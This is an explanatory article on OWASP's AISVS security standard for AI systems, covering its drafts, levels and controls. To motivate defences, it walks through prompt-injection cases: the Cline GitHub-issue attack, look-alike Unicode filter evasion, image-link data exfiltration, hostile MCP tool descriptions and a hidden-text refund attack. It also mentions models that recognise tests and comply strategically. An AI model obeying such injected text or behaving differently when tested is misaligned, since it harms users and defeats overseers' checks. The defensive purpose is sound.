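# The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS)

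## What the AISVS is and how it reached version 1.0

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a free catalogue of security requirements for systems that use AI. It is for the people who build these systems and the testers and auditors who check them, and its contributors write it in a public GitHub repository. Each requirement is a numbered sentence that begins with "Verify that", such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", and a system either meets it or fails it. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026 with 12 chapters and 191 requirements. Each requirement has a verification level from 1 (a baseline for every AI system) to 3 (high assurance, for settings such as critical infrastructure).

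OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation with more than 250 local chapters. It publishes free tools, standards and teaching material on software security. Its best-known publication is probably the Top 10, a short list of serious risks to web applications.

### The model: a standard for web applications

OWASP modelled the AISVS on its older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which covers web applications. The foundation sponsored the first work on the ASVS in 2008 through the Summer of Code programme. According to OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* page, the team released version 5.0.0 at a conference in Barcelona on 30 May 2025. That version has about 350 requirements in 17 categories, according to Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, and it was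 still the latest in November 2026.

The ASVS began as a response to a problem in the market for security testing. Two firms could both sell a "web application security test" and do very different amounts of work, and buyers could not easily tell the difference. A shared list of checks defines what the work includes. OWASP says the ASVS can be used to measure how far to trust an application, to guide what gets built, and to provide wording for contracts. CREST, which accredits security testing companies, runs a programme whose tests follow the ASVS, and the App Defense Alliance based its web application profile on it.

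A team that reads OWASP's list of top risks for applications built on large language models learns that prompt injection (explained below) is a leading danger, but the list gives it nothing to show a customer. A verification standard turns such risks into conditions that somebody can check. For example, command injection is an attack in which text typed by a user ends up running as a command on the server. The matching ASVS requirement is that the application protects against this and that its calls to the operating system use parameterised queries or suitable encoding. A tester can read the code, record a pass or a fail, and expect a second tester to reach the same answer. However, a verification standard is longer than a list of risks, and a pass covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

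The ASVS's creators deliberately left AI out of version 5.0. SoftwareMill's *What's new in ASVS 5.0* quotes their reason: "It is worth a separate standard".

### Where ordinary application security stops

The standard defence against command injection is to keep instructions and data apart. The program fixes the command in advance and puts the user's text in a slot where the computer cannot run it. A language model has no such slot, because the developer's instructions, the user's question and any fetched documents all reach it as one sequence of text. Markers can show who supplied each part, but the model has only learned in training to give them weight, and nothing forces it to treat the parts differently.

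Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its rules and list other people's orders. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a software tool, so the user may never see it. A blog essay, *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), describes how the security researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that an attacker could compromise the production releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, by opening a GitHub issue with a carefully worded title. The title led the model that processed it to install a malicious package, and from there the attack reached the credentials used to publish Cline's software. The steps after the injection were fairly conventional.

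The damage in that case came from what the model could do. An agent is a system in which a model plans steps and acts through software tools: a travel assistant, say, that searches for flights and then books one. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications find and call outside tools and data. A coding assistant might use it to read a company's bug tracker. OWASP's preface to the working draft of March 2026 warns of agents that act on injected instructions "they cannot distinguish from legitimate ones". (A working draft here means the text of the AISVS at any date before the June 2026 release.)

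Stored text can also carry an attack. A vector database holds numerical representations of text, which a system searches to find relevant passages for a model. A help-desk assistant, for instance, uses one to find the manual pages closest in meaning to a question. Anyone who can add a page to the database can get text into the model's input, and a poorly secured search can return one customer's documents to another.

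A second gap is that reviewers can't check a model's behaviour by reading code alone, as they can with ordinary software. The behaviour also depends on the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can review those line by line. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. For example, an attacker might add examples to a spam filter's training set so that the filter lets through any message containing a certain phrase, without any change to its source code.

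Many organisations could not inspect the weights even if they knew how, because they use hosted models, which the provider runs and the customer reaches over an interface. If a bank's chatbot uses a model on an AI company's servers, for example, the bank sees only the questions sent and the answers returned.

The remaining option is to test behaviour, where there is a third difference. Komenda (2026), in *OWASP AISVS*, a talk by one of the project's leaders, contrasts the static assumptions of older security practice with the probabilistic outputs of AI. A web form that rejects a malformed date will keep rejecting it unless somebody changes the code, whereas a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, further weakens the evidence. A model that detects that the company in a test scenario is fictional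 may behave more carefully than it would with real customers.

The draft preface tells organisations to apply the AISVS together with the older ASVS, which still covers session management, SQL injection and similar matters.

### From the first outline to the release

Jim Manico founded the AISVS project. He runs Manicode Security, which trains developers in secure coding, and he was lead author of version 3 of the ASVS in 2015. The project's GitHub repository dates from 5 May 2025, twenty-five days before ASVS 5.0 came out. OWASP already had a standard for systems built on language models, the *Large Language Model Security Verification Standard*. Manico presented the new project online in June 2025. According to the announcement, OWASP's *AISVS*, he would explain why AI needs its own standard and describe the main controls for data, model development and deployment.

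That announcement used the name "AISVS 1.0" a year before the release. The drafts used it too, and in March 2026 OWASP's frontispiece still read "Version 1.0 (Working Draft), 2025". A page from before June 2026 that cites "AISVS 1.0" is therefore describing a draft, and its chapter numbers and counts may not match the released text.

The chapter list changed at least twice. In August 2025 the repository's front page listed 13 chapters and two project leaders, Manico and Russ Memisyazici. By March 2026 the draft had 14 chapters and the project had four leaders. The released version has 12 chapters.

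| Outline, August 2025 | Working draft, March 2026 | Version 1.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training Data Governance & Bias Management | 1. Training Data Integrity & Traceability | 1. Training Data Integrity & Traceability |
| 2. User Input Validation | 2. User Input Validation | 2. Input Validation |
| 3. Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control | 3. Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control | 3. Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control |
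| 4. Infrastructure, Configuration & Deployment Security | 4. Infrastructure, Configuration & Deployment Security | 4. Infrastructure, Configuration & Deployment Security |
| 5. Access Control & Identity | 5. Access Control & Identity | 5. Access Control & Identity for AI Components & Users |
| 6. Supply Chain Security for Models, Frameworks & Data | 6. Supply Chain Security for Models, Frameworks & Data | 6. Supply Chain Security for Models |
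| 7. Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance | 7. Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance | 7. Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance |
| 8. Memory, Embeddings & Vector Database Security | 8. Memory, Embeddings & Vector Database Security | 8. Memory, Embeddings & Vector Database Security |
| 9. Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security | 9. Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security | 9. Orchestration & Agentic Security |
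| (no chapter) | 10. Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security | 10. Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security |
| 10. Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance | 11. Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance | 11. Adversarial Robustness |
| 11. Privacy Protection & Personal Data Management | 12. Privacy Protection & Personal Data Management | (no chapter) |
| 12. Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection | 13. Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection | 12. Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection |
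| 13. Human Oversight and Trust | 14. Human Oversight and Trust | (no chapter) |

The chapter numbers changed along with the titles. Chapter 12 covers monitoring in the outline, privacy in the spring draft and monitoring again in the release, so any citation that leaves out the version is unreliable.

Bias was the first topic dropped from the chapter titles. In the 2025 outline it was part of the title of chapter 1, and the front page at the time described a checklist for "the security and ethical considerations" of AI applications. By March 2026 the chapter's title referred to integrity and traceability, and the project's description mentioned only security. No chapter title has included bias since.

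Privacy and human oversight were still full chapters in March 2026, but neither is a chapter in version 1.0. The chapter on agents covers part of human oversight. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's account for security executives from the assurance company LRQA, lists human approval for high-impact actions and kill-switch mechanisms among that chapter's requirements. No chapter in the list obviously replaces the one on privacy, although OWASP names the processing of personal data as one reason to aim for level 2.

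The number of requirements fell much further than the number of chapters. In a conference talk abstract, the four project leaders announced more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters (Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues, 2026). The release has fewer than half as many requirements. Losing two chapters can hardly explain that, because those two would have had to hold more than half of the draft's requirements. The average chapter went from nearly 30 requirements to about 16, so the leaders must have deleted or merged many requirements in the remaining chapters. The standard may not have lost as much substance, since one broad requirement can replace several narrow ones.

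OWASP gives no reason for the cuts, either on the project's front page or in its release policy. The project's statement that the AISVS is not a governance framework probably does not explain them, although privacy and oversight often fall under governance. That statement was already on the front page in March 2026, above a chapter list that included both subjects. The draft preface from the same month also listed privacy, along with security and safety, among the risks that a requirement could address.

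The exact day of the release is also hard to confirm. Xygeni, a software vendor that exhibited at OWASP's conference in Vienna, reported it as 24 June 2026, "during the event itself", in *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026). However, OWASP's conference programme (2026) scheduled the opening remarks for the morning of Thursday 25 June and the four leaders' talk on the AISVS for 11:30 that morning. The repository's front page gives no release date. A copy of OWASP's *AISVS Release Policy* from 18 June already labels the folder for version 1.0 as released, though it may only describe the planned folder layout. June 2026 is a safe date, but the 24th depends on Xygeni's report. Xygeni's count of 514 requirements in 14 chapters for version 1.0 is unreliable because it conflicts with the repository.

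### People, licence and the next version

OWASP lists Manico, Otto Sulin, Rico Komenda and Memisyazici as the project's current leaders. The Vienna programme lists Sulin as head of security at the software company Supermetrics, Memisyazici as an architecture leader at the insurance broker Aon, and Komenda as a senior security consultant. The project is still small compared with the ASVS, on which it is modelled. In August 2026 the AISVS repository had 437 GitHub stars, a rough measure of interest, up from 26 a year before. The ASVS had 3,683 in November.

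The text is licensed under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0. Anyone may copy, translate or adapt it, including commercially, if they credit the project and publish any adaptation under the same terms.

OWASP listed version 1.0 as the latest stable version in late August 2026. Its text is locked, and new work goes into a folder for version 1.01, which the front page marked as in progress. There is no sign of a 1.01 release as of December 2026. OWASP has no fixed schedule for minor versions and releases one when there are enough changes to include. Its policy allows a minor version to add, change or remove requirements but not to change the list of chapters, so privacy and human oversight could return as chapters only in a version 2.0.

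## How a requirement is written, graded, cited and tested

In the preface to the March 2026 working draft, OWASP derived four tests for a requirement from the words of the standard's name. The control had to be specific to AI, meaning that it acted on the data, the model or its operation, the pipeline or the agent, and countered a risk particular to AI systems. It had to directly mitigate an identified security, privacy or safety risk, so a control that only saved money was out of scope. An assessor had to be able to confirm it objectively by testing, inspection or audit, which excluded general advice to be careful with training data. It also had to follow the structure and terminology of the rest of the standard.

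OWASP gives a shorter formula on the front page of version 1.0, that every requirement should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". This keeps the test of objectivity and adds that somebody must be able to build the control. The other tests are easier to check in the requirements themselves, and a late edit that OWASP merged into the version 1.0 text shows many of them. The edit is undated, but its wording and number for the requirement on credential rotation, discussed below, match the release exactly.

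The edited text applies the AI-specific test more strictly than the draft did. One example is its treatment of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The spring 2026 draft of the robustness chapter, OWASP's *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*, allowed any rate limit that made large-scale harvesting of answers impractical. The late 1.0 text requires limits sized to the threat of extraction, "not solely as a generic API throttle", so an ordinary traffic limit that any web service might have no longer passes.

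The form is also consistent throughout the edited text. Earlier drafts had a Role column that assigned each requirement to the developer, the verifier or both. OWASP had dropped it from the chapter on agents by April 2026, so a team now has to decide for itself who is responsible for each requirement.

Version 1.0 meets the test of objectivity less consistently than the other tests. For example, one level 3 requirement in the edited text is that suspected extraction must trigger responses "proportional to estimated extraction risk". Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same system's responses are proportional.

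### The three levels

The level belongs to the requirement, and an organisation picks a target level according to the risk of its system. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, so a team that aims for level 2 has to meet both sets. The section of version 1.0 on shutting agents down has one requirement at each level, at least as the late edit left it:

| Level | Systems it is meant for | Example |
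|---|---|---|
| 1 | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems | A person can halt the model at once with a manual kill switch |
| 2 | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data | The system blocks an action if human approval does not arrive in time |
| 3 | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries | The kill switch works over a channel separate from the agent's own software |

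Level 3 here guards against a stronger attacker than level 1 does. A simple kill switch is enough against an agent that has gone wrong by accident. But if an attacker controls the software the agent runs in, a stop command that passes through that software may never take effect.

OWASP advises aiming for at least level 2 in most production systems. Level 1 alone is mostly for internal tools and experiments. Some systems fit the descriptions of more than one level. A bank's chatbot, for example, is customer-facing, which suggests level 2, but it also belongs to a regulated industry, which suggests level 3. The bank has to choose between them using its own risk assessment, because the AISVS includes no method for assessing risk.

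The grading is a judgement, and OWASP revised it during 2026. The April draft put the requirement that each agent have its own cryptographic identity at level 1. The late 1.0 text puts it at level 2, so an internal tool aiming for level 1 can now pass even if several agents share one identity.

### One requirement in two wordings

An agent proves who it is with credentials such as keys, certificates or tokens. A travel assistant, for example, might hold a token that lets it log in to an airline's booking service. Rotating the token means replacing it and cancelling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working.

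In April 2026 the draft chapter on agents, OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, had a long requirement about this, numbered 9.4.4. It joined four demands in one sentence: rotation on a defined schedule, rotation on signs of compromise, rapid revocation, and quarantine when somebody suspects a compromise or an impostor. Version 1.0 keeps only the schedule: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor would need roughly this evidence:

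| Demand | Evidence | April 2026 draft | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation on a schedule | The written schedule and the issue dates of each agent's credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation on signs of compromise | A list of the signs that count, the alert rules, and records of rotations that followed an alert | Yes | No |
| Rapid revocation | The time between an alert and the moment other systems refused the old credential | Yes | No |
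| Quarantine | Incident records, or a drill in which staff raise a false alarm and the agent loses its access | Yes | No |

The short version is much easier to test than the draft. If the schedule is 30 days, the auditor checks the issue dates for a sample of agents and looks for gaps longer than 30 days. A second auditor with the same records will reach the same answer. The draft gives no number for "rapid". Under it, a company that has never suspected a compromise has no records to show and would have to stage a drill. A team that meets three of the draft's four demands still has to record a single pass or fail.

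The version 1.0 wording gives a good deal less protection than the April wording. Suppose a company rotates credentials every 90 days and a thief copies a token the day after a rotation. The token then works for another 89 days. The April wording required a company that noticed the theft to revoke the token quickly, but under version 1.0 it could leave the token active until the next scheduled rotation and still pass. Version 1.0 also sets no maximum time between rotations, so rotating once every five years would technically qualify. None of the other three requirements in that section of the late 1.0 text covers revocation.

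Both wordings are at level 3, so a production system that follows the general advice and stops at level 2 does not have to meet this requirement.

OWASP could also have made the rotation requirement testable by splitting it, as it had done with another requirement earlier in the same chapter. An older draft required that a request for human approval show the exact action and that the approval apply only to that action. OWASP split this into four requirements: the request displays the full details, a cryptographic signature ties the approval to them, each approval works only once, and it expires after a defined time. The same edit removed a neighbouring requirement that confirmations expire "quickly", which sets no measurable limit. Splitting keeps the protection and lets each demand be tested separately, but it lengthens the list. The two sections in that edit grew from seven requirements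 to eleven. Splitting the rotation requirement would have added three more while the total was falling from over 400 to 191, which may be why OWASP shortened it instead.

### Identifiers and releases

The full identifier of the short requirement is v1.0-C9.4.3, which stands for version 1.0, chapter 9, section 4, requirement 3. The version matters because 9.4.3 referred to three different requirements in the spring of 2026. In the April draft, it required tamper-evident audit logs. Just before the late edit, it covered what each log record should contain. The edit deleted that requirement, so credential rotation moved from 9.4.4 to 9.4.3.

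That edit deleted at least 12 requirements about logs and records from six chapters. OWASP may have moved some of them to version 1.0's chapter on logging. Most of the deletions changed the numbers of the requirements below them, and some documents still cite the old numbers. For example, OWASP's *付録 D*, the Japanese edition of the draft's inventory of controls, lists 9.4.3 next to tamper-evident audit logs, but in version 1.0 that number refers to credential rotation.

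An identifier without a version refers to the latest release, which is risky in a contract because the supplier's obligation could change when the next version comes out. A citation to a draft also needs the draft's date, because the drafts were labelled 1.0 too.

The release policy limits how far such changes can go from now on. OWASP distinguishes three kinds of change:

- A patch corrects typos, broken links and unclear language. It may not change the condition that a tester checks or the level, and it gets no version number of its own.
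- A minor release, such as 1.01, may add or remove requirements, or change their wording and level. It may not add, remove or rename chapters and sections, or change the stated goal of a chapter.
- A major release, such as 2.0, may change anything, including the numbering.

Whether a change is a patch or a minor release depends on whether an auditor would ask for or accept different evidence. Fixing a spelling mistake in v1.0-C9.4.3 would be a patch. Adding "and on signs of compromise" would take a minor release, because the auditor would then want incident records as well as a schedule. A new section on stolen credentials would have to wait for version 2.0.

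OWASP limits what a minor release can change because each requirement's identifier encodes its chapter and section. If a minor release gave section 9.4 a new subject, every older citation to it would become ambiguous, so only major releases can make that kind of change. The rules don't prevent a minor release from changing how strict a single requirement is, so v1.01-C9.4.3 could be stricter or looser than v1.0-C9.4.3.

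Under the policy, when work on version 2.0 begins, OWASP will announce a maintenance period during which the 1.x line continues to receive minor releases and corrections. Organisations will not have to move to 2.0 before that period ends. OWASP will then lock the 1.x line, but its identifiers will remain valid for citation.

### From the requirement to the test

OWASP suggests using the requirements as a design checklist, in automated build checks and code reviews, in penetration tests and audits, and when evaluating vendors. The requirements are too short to explain how to do this. For example, "Rotate on a defined schedule" does not list the records to request or the tools to use.

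That material is in a separate research wiki, which covers all 191 requirements across 60 pages. Its tables have three columns. "Threat Mitigated" lists the attack techniques, known software vulnerabilities and real incidents that the control is meant to counter. "Verification Approach" gives audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect. "Gaps & Notes" rates the maturity of the available tools and lists open research questions and implementation difficulties.

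The last column helps readers judge a failed check. A team may fail because it neglected an established control or because no reliable tool exists yet, and the requirement alone does not show which. The wiki is context for the standard, however, and a system must still meet the requirement as written.

### Screening without a detection rate

Requirement 2.1.1 in the spring 2026 draft was to screen inputs for prompt injection with a set of detection rules or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). A critic objected that the requirement set no standard for how well the screening must work, so a filter that stops half of all attacks would pass as easily as one that stops nearly all.

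A persistent attacker may get past even a very good filter. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of 200 attempts is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 87%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the filter would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 4,000.

Real attempts are not independent. Two hundred near-copies of one message may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Text that passes the filter must still mislead the model and get past any limits on what the model can do. Even so, the calculation shows that a buyer learns little from hearing only that a filter exists.

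Version 1.0 has the same weakness in a neighbouring requirement. In the late text, 2.2.1 requires a classifier to score every prompt for violence, self-harm, hate and sexual content against "configurable thresholds". A threshold here is the score at which the filter blocks a prompt, not the share of harmful prompts it catches, so a team could set it so high that the filter blocked almost nothing. The section on testing before deployment has a similar gap. Its introduction requires models to "pass" defined validations, but requirement 3.2.1 requires only that they "undergo" the tests.

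The objection applies to some parts of the standard more than others. In the draft chapter on robustness, OWASP required teams to measure and document how often one kind of detector flags harmless input (its false-positive rate). Another requirement in that chapter set a benchmark for attacks that try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such attacks had to do no meaningfully better than random guessing, which would mean an accuracy close to 50% if half of the records in a test were in the training data.

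One reply to the critic is that fixed thresholds would soon be outdated and would not suit every application. A filter that catches 99% of last year's attacks may catch far fewer of this year's, and a rate that is suitable for a recipe assistant would be too low for an agent that can move money. OWASP does not make this argument, but its release policy is based on the premise that AI changes quickly and that the AISVS must be updated more often than most security standards.

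This does not address the critic's request, which was for a method of deciding what counts as good enough for each control, and explicitly not for prescribed numbers. OWASP could provide one by requiring each team to set its own target, measure its filter against a current collection of attacks, and record both missed attacks and false positives. The draft requirement on false positives already did part of this. Until the screening requirements do the same, a buyer should ask for the measured rates separately.

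### Models that recognise a test

The same critic raised evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence from any test of its behaviour. The critic added that researchers had already found current models complying for strategic reasons.

The spring draft did cover the problem in requirement 11.1.5, under which alignment evaluation (testing whether a model behaves as intended) had to include checks for whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OWASP put the requirement at level 3, but the critic thought it belonged at level 1 because the value of the other test results depends on these checks.

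Many requirements cover software around the model, which works the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. For example, one requirement in version 1.0's chapter on vector databases keeps the identifiers of different customers' data from colliding, and a tester can check that without running a language model. A tester can also check the rule that an action stays blocked when human approval does not arrive in time, by replacing the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden action and seeing whether the system refuses. Nearly all of the 45 requirements in the April draft of the chapter on agents were of this type, including one that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, must make access decisions.

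This reply is strong for agents, because software can block the actions that do the worst damage. It does not help with requirements about what the model says or refuses to say. The late 1.0 text requires automated safety evaluation before deployment at level 1. At level 2, a team that compresses a model must repeat the same safety and alignment tests on the compressed version. Both requirements depend on how the model behaves under test, and neither includes a check for evaluation awareness. If that check remains at level 3, as in the draft, a production system at level 2 can pass its safety tests without anyone checking whether the model recognised them as tests.

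Observing a system in real use can supply some of the missing evidence. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigation after incidents as separate parts of oversight. A bank could compare how often its chatbot refuses improper requests in the test suite and in similar conversations with real customers. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test results, but a small one would not confirm them, because the model may be responding to both settings as tests.

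## What the twelve chapters require

Four of the twelve chapters in version 1.0 cover data and models, six cover the running application, and two cover agents and their tools. Requirements from drafts dated March or April 2026 may have different wording or levels in version 1.0, or may not appear in it.

### Data and models

The first chapter covers the integrity and traceability of training data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data since the team approved it. Teams usually check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits even one example. Traceability means that the team records where each dataset came from and which models were trained on it, so it can find the models it has to retrain if a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples.

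A hash doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the data was approved. For example, if a company retrains its spam filter on messages that users report as wrongly blocked, a spammer with a few hundred accounts can report his own messages and teach the filter to let them through. In March 2026, OWASP's draft chapter on robustness covered a similar loop, in which a team reuses blocked inputs and filtered outputs as training data. At level 3, the team had to verify the integrity of that data, check it for poisoning and have people review it.

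The supply chain chapter covers models that a team gets from somebody else, for instance by downloading weights from a public repository. A common defence is a digital signature. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and the team checks the signature before loading the model. The April draft required this kind of check for agents' tools at level 2. A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the model was trained on poisoned data.

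The lifecycle chapter covers how models change after they arrive. Compression, for example, often stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. The rounding can change a borderline decision, so a model that narrowly refused a request may now comply. Repeating the safety tests on the compressed model can catch such changes, and the late 1.0 text requires this at level 2. The March draft on robustness went further at level 1, requiring a team to run its alignment tests on every update or release and to keep the tests under version control. Version control helps to show whether a better score came from a better model or an easier test.

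The robustness chapter covers attacks on the model itself. At level 1, the March draft required high-risk models to be tested against known attack techniques. Level 3 added tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defence in use and can succeed even when every published attack fails.

At level 2, that draft required teams that trained on sensitive data to use differentially private training and document the "privacy budget", written ε. At each step, this method limits how far any single record can move the weights and then adds random noise. This guarantees that including one person's record makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without that record, apart from a very small extra probability. With ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, but with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee (although real attacks usually achieve less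 than the bound permits). The draft set no maximum, so a team could document a budget of 8 and still meet the requirement.

### The running application

The chapter on input validation includes steps to take before any filter looks for prompt injection. *The first real standard for AI security* describes an April 2026 draft requirement to normalise text before splitting it into the units the model reads. An attacker can replace the "a" in "password" with an identical-looking Cyrillic letter, or insert invisible characters. A filter searching for the word then misses it, but the model may still understand it. Standard Unicode normalisation does not merge Cyrillic and Latin letters, so a team also needs a table of look-alikes. The essay's list of level 1 basics includes treating text extracted from images and audio as untrusted, because an instruction in a photograph can mislead a model just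 as a typed one can.

For access control, OWASP's March inventory of draft controls lists a central identity provider, a second login factor for high-risk operations, and signed tokens. A signed token is a short record of who the user is, with a signature that a service can check on its own. If a user edits the record to make himself an administrator, the signature is no longer valid.

The infrastructure chapter covers the machines and networks that AI systems run on. OWASP's April draft also had a level 1 infrastructure requirement in its chapter on agents. It required separate runtimes and network segments for agents that served different customers, and for agents in test and in production, with all connections between them blocked by default. This prevents an agent that misbehaves in a test from reaching the production database.

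An attacker may have influenced what the model writes, so the March 2026 draft, *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, required at level 1 that other components treat model output as untrusted input, for instance by using parameterised queries.

At level 2, the same draft covered an attack that needs no click from the customer. An injected instruction tells a chatbot to include an image in its answer and to put the customer's address in the image's link. The customer's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the address to the attacker's server. The draft called for turning off automatic loading or restricting it to approved sites. This works even when the injection succeeds, because the browser never contacts the attacker's server.

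Vector databases need permission checks on every way of searching them. The catalogue of controls from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, applies document-level permissions to similarity searches, searches filtered by metadata, and hybrids of the two. If a law firm's assistant checked permissions only on ordinary similarity searches, a lawyer could find a restricted file by filtering on the client's name. The version 1.0 rule against colliding customer identifiers supports these checks, which fail if two customers share an identifier.

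The last chapter, on monitoring and logging, matters most after something has gone wrong. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* recommends recording the input, any detection signals, the model version, errors, and the output with any filtering applied to it. It also recommends tamper-evident logs. In one common design, each record contains the hash of the previous record, so if an intruder edits an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. The intruder would have to rewrite every later record to restore the match, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would still reveal the change.

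### Agents

According to Beard, the chapter on agents in version 1.0 sets requirements for execution budgets, circuit breakers, human approval, tool isolation, agent identity and runtime authorisation. OWASP's April 2026 draft shows how these were worked out in detail.

An execution budget limits what an agent may use on one task. At level 1, the draft required limits on time, model usage, money, the number of parallel subtasks, and how deeply subtasks could start further subtasks. If each subtask has its own budget, the total can far exceed the limit for one task. Suppose an agent answering a customer question may start five subtasks, each of those may start five more, and so on for four rounds. There would be 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 tasks. If each may spend a dollar, answering the question can cost 781 dollars without any task exceeding its limit.

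Level 2 therefore added a running total for the whole chain of tasks, with a hard stop when the total reached a threshold. It also required circuit breakers, which end execution when an agent exceeds its budget. The draft did not allow a single cap on token use at the gateway as a substitute. Such a cap cannot limit how deeply tasks branch or how long a tool runs, so the software that runs the agent has to enforce the budget.

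Tool isolation limits the damage when a tool is malicious or compromised. The draft required, at level 1, that each tool run in a sandbox with only the file, network and system access it needs. For example, a tool that converts PDF files to text has to read one file and write another. If a malicious PDF takes control of it, the attacker still has no network connection and no access to other customers' files. A tool that exceeded its time or memory limit had to stop altogether, because a partial result might mislead the agent in its next step.

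An agent also needs its own identity. If it logs in as the employee it works for, it gets all of that employee's permissions, and no one can tell from the log which of them deleted a file. The draft required agents to authenticate as themselves and to carry a protected record of the user they were acting for. At level 2, an action had to pass two separate checks, one against the agent's permissions and one against what the user had delegated. Suppose an agent may refund any order up to 100 dollars, and a customer has rights only over her own orders. While helping her, the agent can refund only her orders, up to 100 dollars each.

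Ordinary software has to apply those tests. When a model proposes an action, a policy engine looks up the relevant permissions in a database and allows or blocks it. The model may have misidentified the user as a manager, but the lookup doesn't use the model's judgment. An injection can therefore change the actions the model proposes without changing which ones the policy engine permits. A related level 2 requirement was to keep passwords and keys out of the model's input, so that no prompt could make the model reveal them.

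The requirement to keep access decisions outside the model is probably the most valuable part of the standard, but it is only as effective as the access rules. For example, if the rules let an agent email anyone, the policy engine won't stop it from emailing an attacker.

### Tools reached through MCP

MCP lets an agent use tools that its developers did not write. The server supplies each tool's description and later returns its results. The model reads both, so a hostile server can put a prompt injection in either.

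Beard's outline of the version 1.0 chapter includes allow-listed servers, token validation on every request, and screening of tool responses. An undated draft of the chapter put all three at level 1. Its allow-list identified each server by name, version and registry, and the agent's software had to refuse any other. The version matters because a server that was harmless when the team approved it can become malicious after an update. For the same reason, the draft also required, at level 2, that the client keep a fingerprint of every tool definition and ask for approval again when one changed.

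The draft required a server to check who issued each access token, which server it was for, whether it had expired and what it permitted. Suppose an agent sends a token to an attacker's weather server, and the attacker tries it on the company's calendar server. The calendar server will reject the token if it checks which server the token is for, but might accept it if it checks only the issuer and expiry date.

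Screening tool responses has the same limits as screening user input. A format check would not have stopped the attack on Cline, for example, because the malicious instruction was a valid issue title. The restrictions on what the agent can do next are still necessary.

MCP changed soon after OWASP released version 1.0 of the AISVS. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) explains that the protocol's largest revision since its launch came out on 28 July and moved enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This makes checks on individual clients and servers more important. Some of those checks may now be out of date, because the new core is stateless and two requirements in the draft chapter concerned sessions. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) counts five stages in the protocol's approach to authentication,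 so a server from an early stage may lack checks that the current specification expects. A test report should therefore give the MCP version as well as the AISVS version.

### A constructed example: the 900-dollar refund

In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to answer customer emails, look up orders and issue refunds. One email contains a complaint about a late parcel, followed by an instruction to refund $900 to an attacker's account. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so an employee who opened the email would not notice it, but the model receives it as ordinary text.

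The input filter may catch the instruction. If it doesn't, and the model proposes the refund, the proposal passes the format check because it has a valid amount and account number.

The policy engine then compares the proposal with the shop's rules. A rule limiting refunds to the original card and the price of the order would stop the attack here. The OWASP draft of April 2026 required hard constraints of this kind at level 1 but left each organisation to write its own. Suppose this shop's only rule is a limit of 1,000 dollars per refund, and it allows refunds to other cards because customers sometimes change banks.

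A refund is a financial transfer, so the system holds it until a person approves it. The request shows a 900-dollar refund to an unfamiliar account for a 40-dollar order, and an attentive employee refuses it.

A cleverer attacker would seek approval for a harmless payment and then swap in a different one. Suppose the shop really owes the customer 40 dollars, and the hidden instruction tells the agent to wait until an employee approves that refund. If the approval is only a note in the system reading "refund approved", the agent can use it to send 900 dollars to the attacker.

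The draft's level 2 requirements prevent this by tying the approval to the exact payment. When the employee approves, the approval service uses a secret key, which the agent does not have, to compute a code:

code = MAC(key; 40 dollars, customer's account, requester, context, one-time number, expiry time)

A MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. Before paying, the payment service recomputes the code from the payment it is about to make. If that payment is 900 dollars to the attacker's account, the result does not match the code that came with the approval, so the service rejects it. Changing only the recipient would also produce a mismatch.

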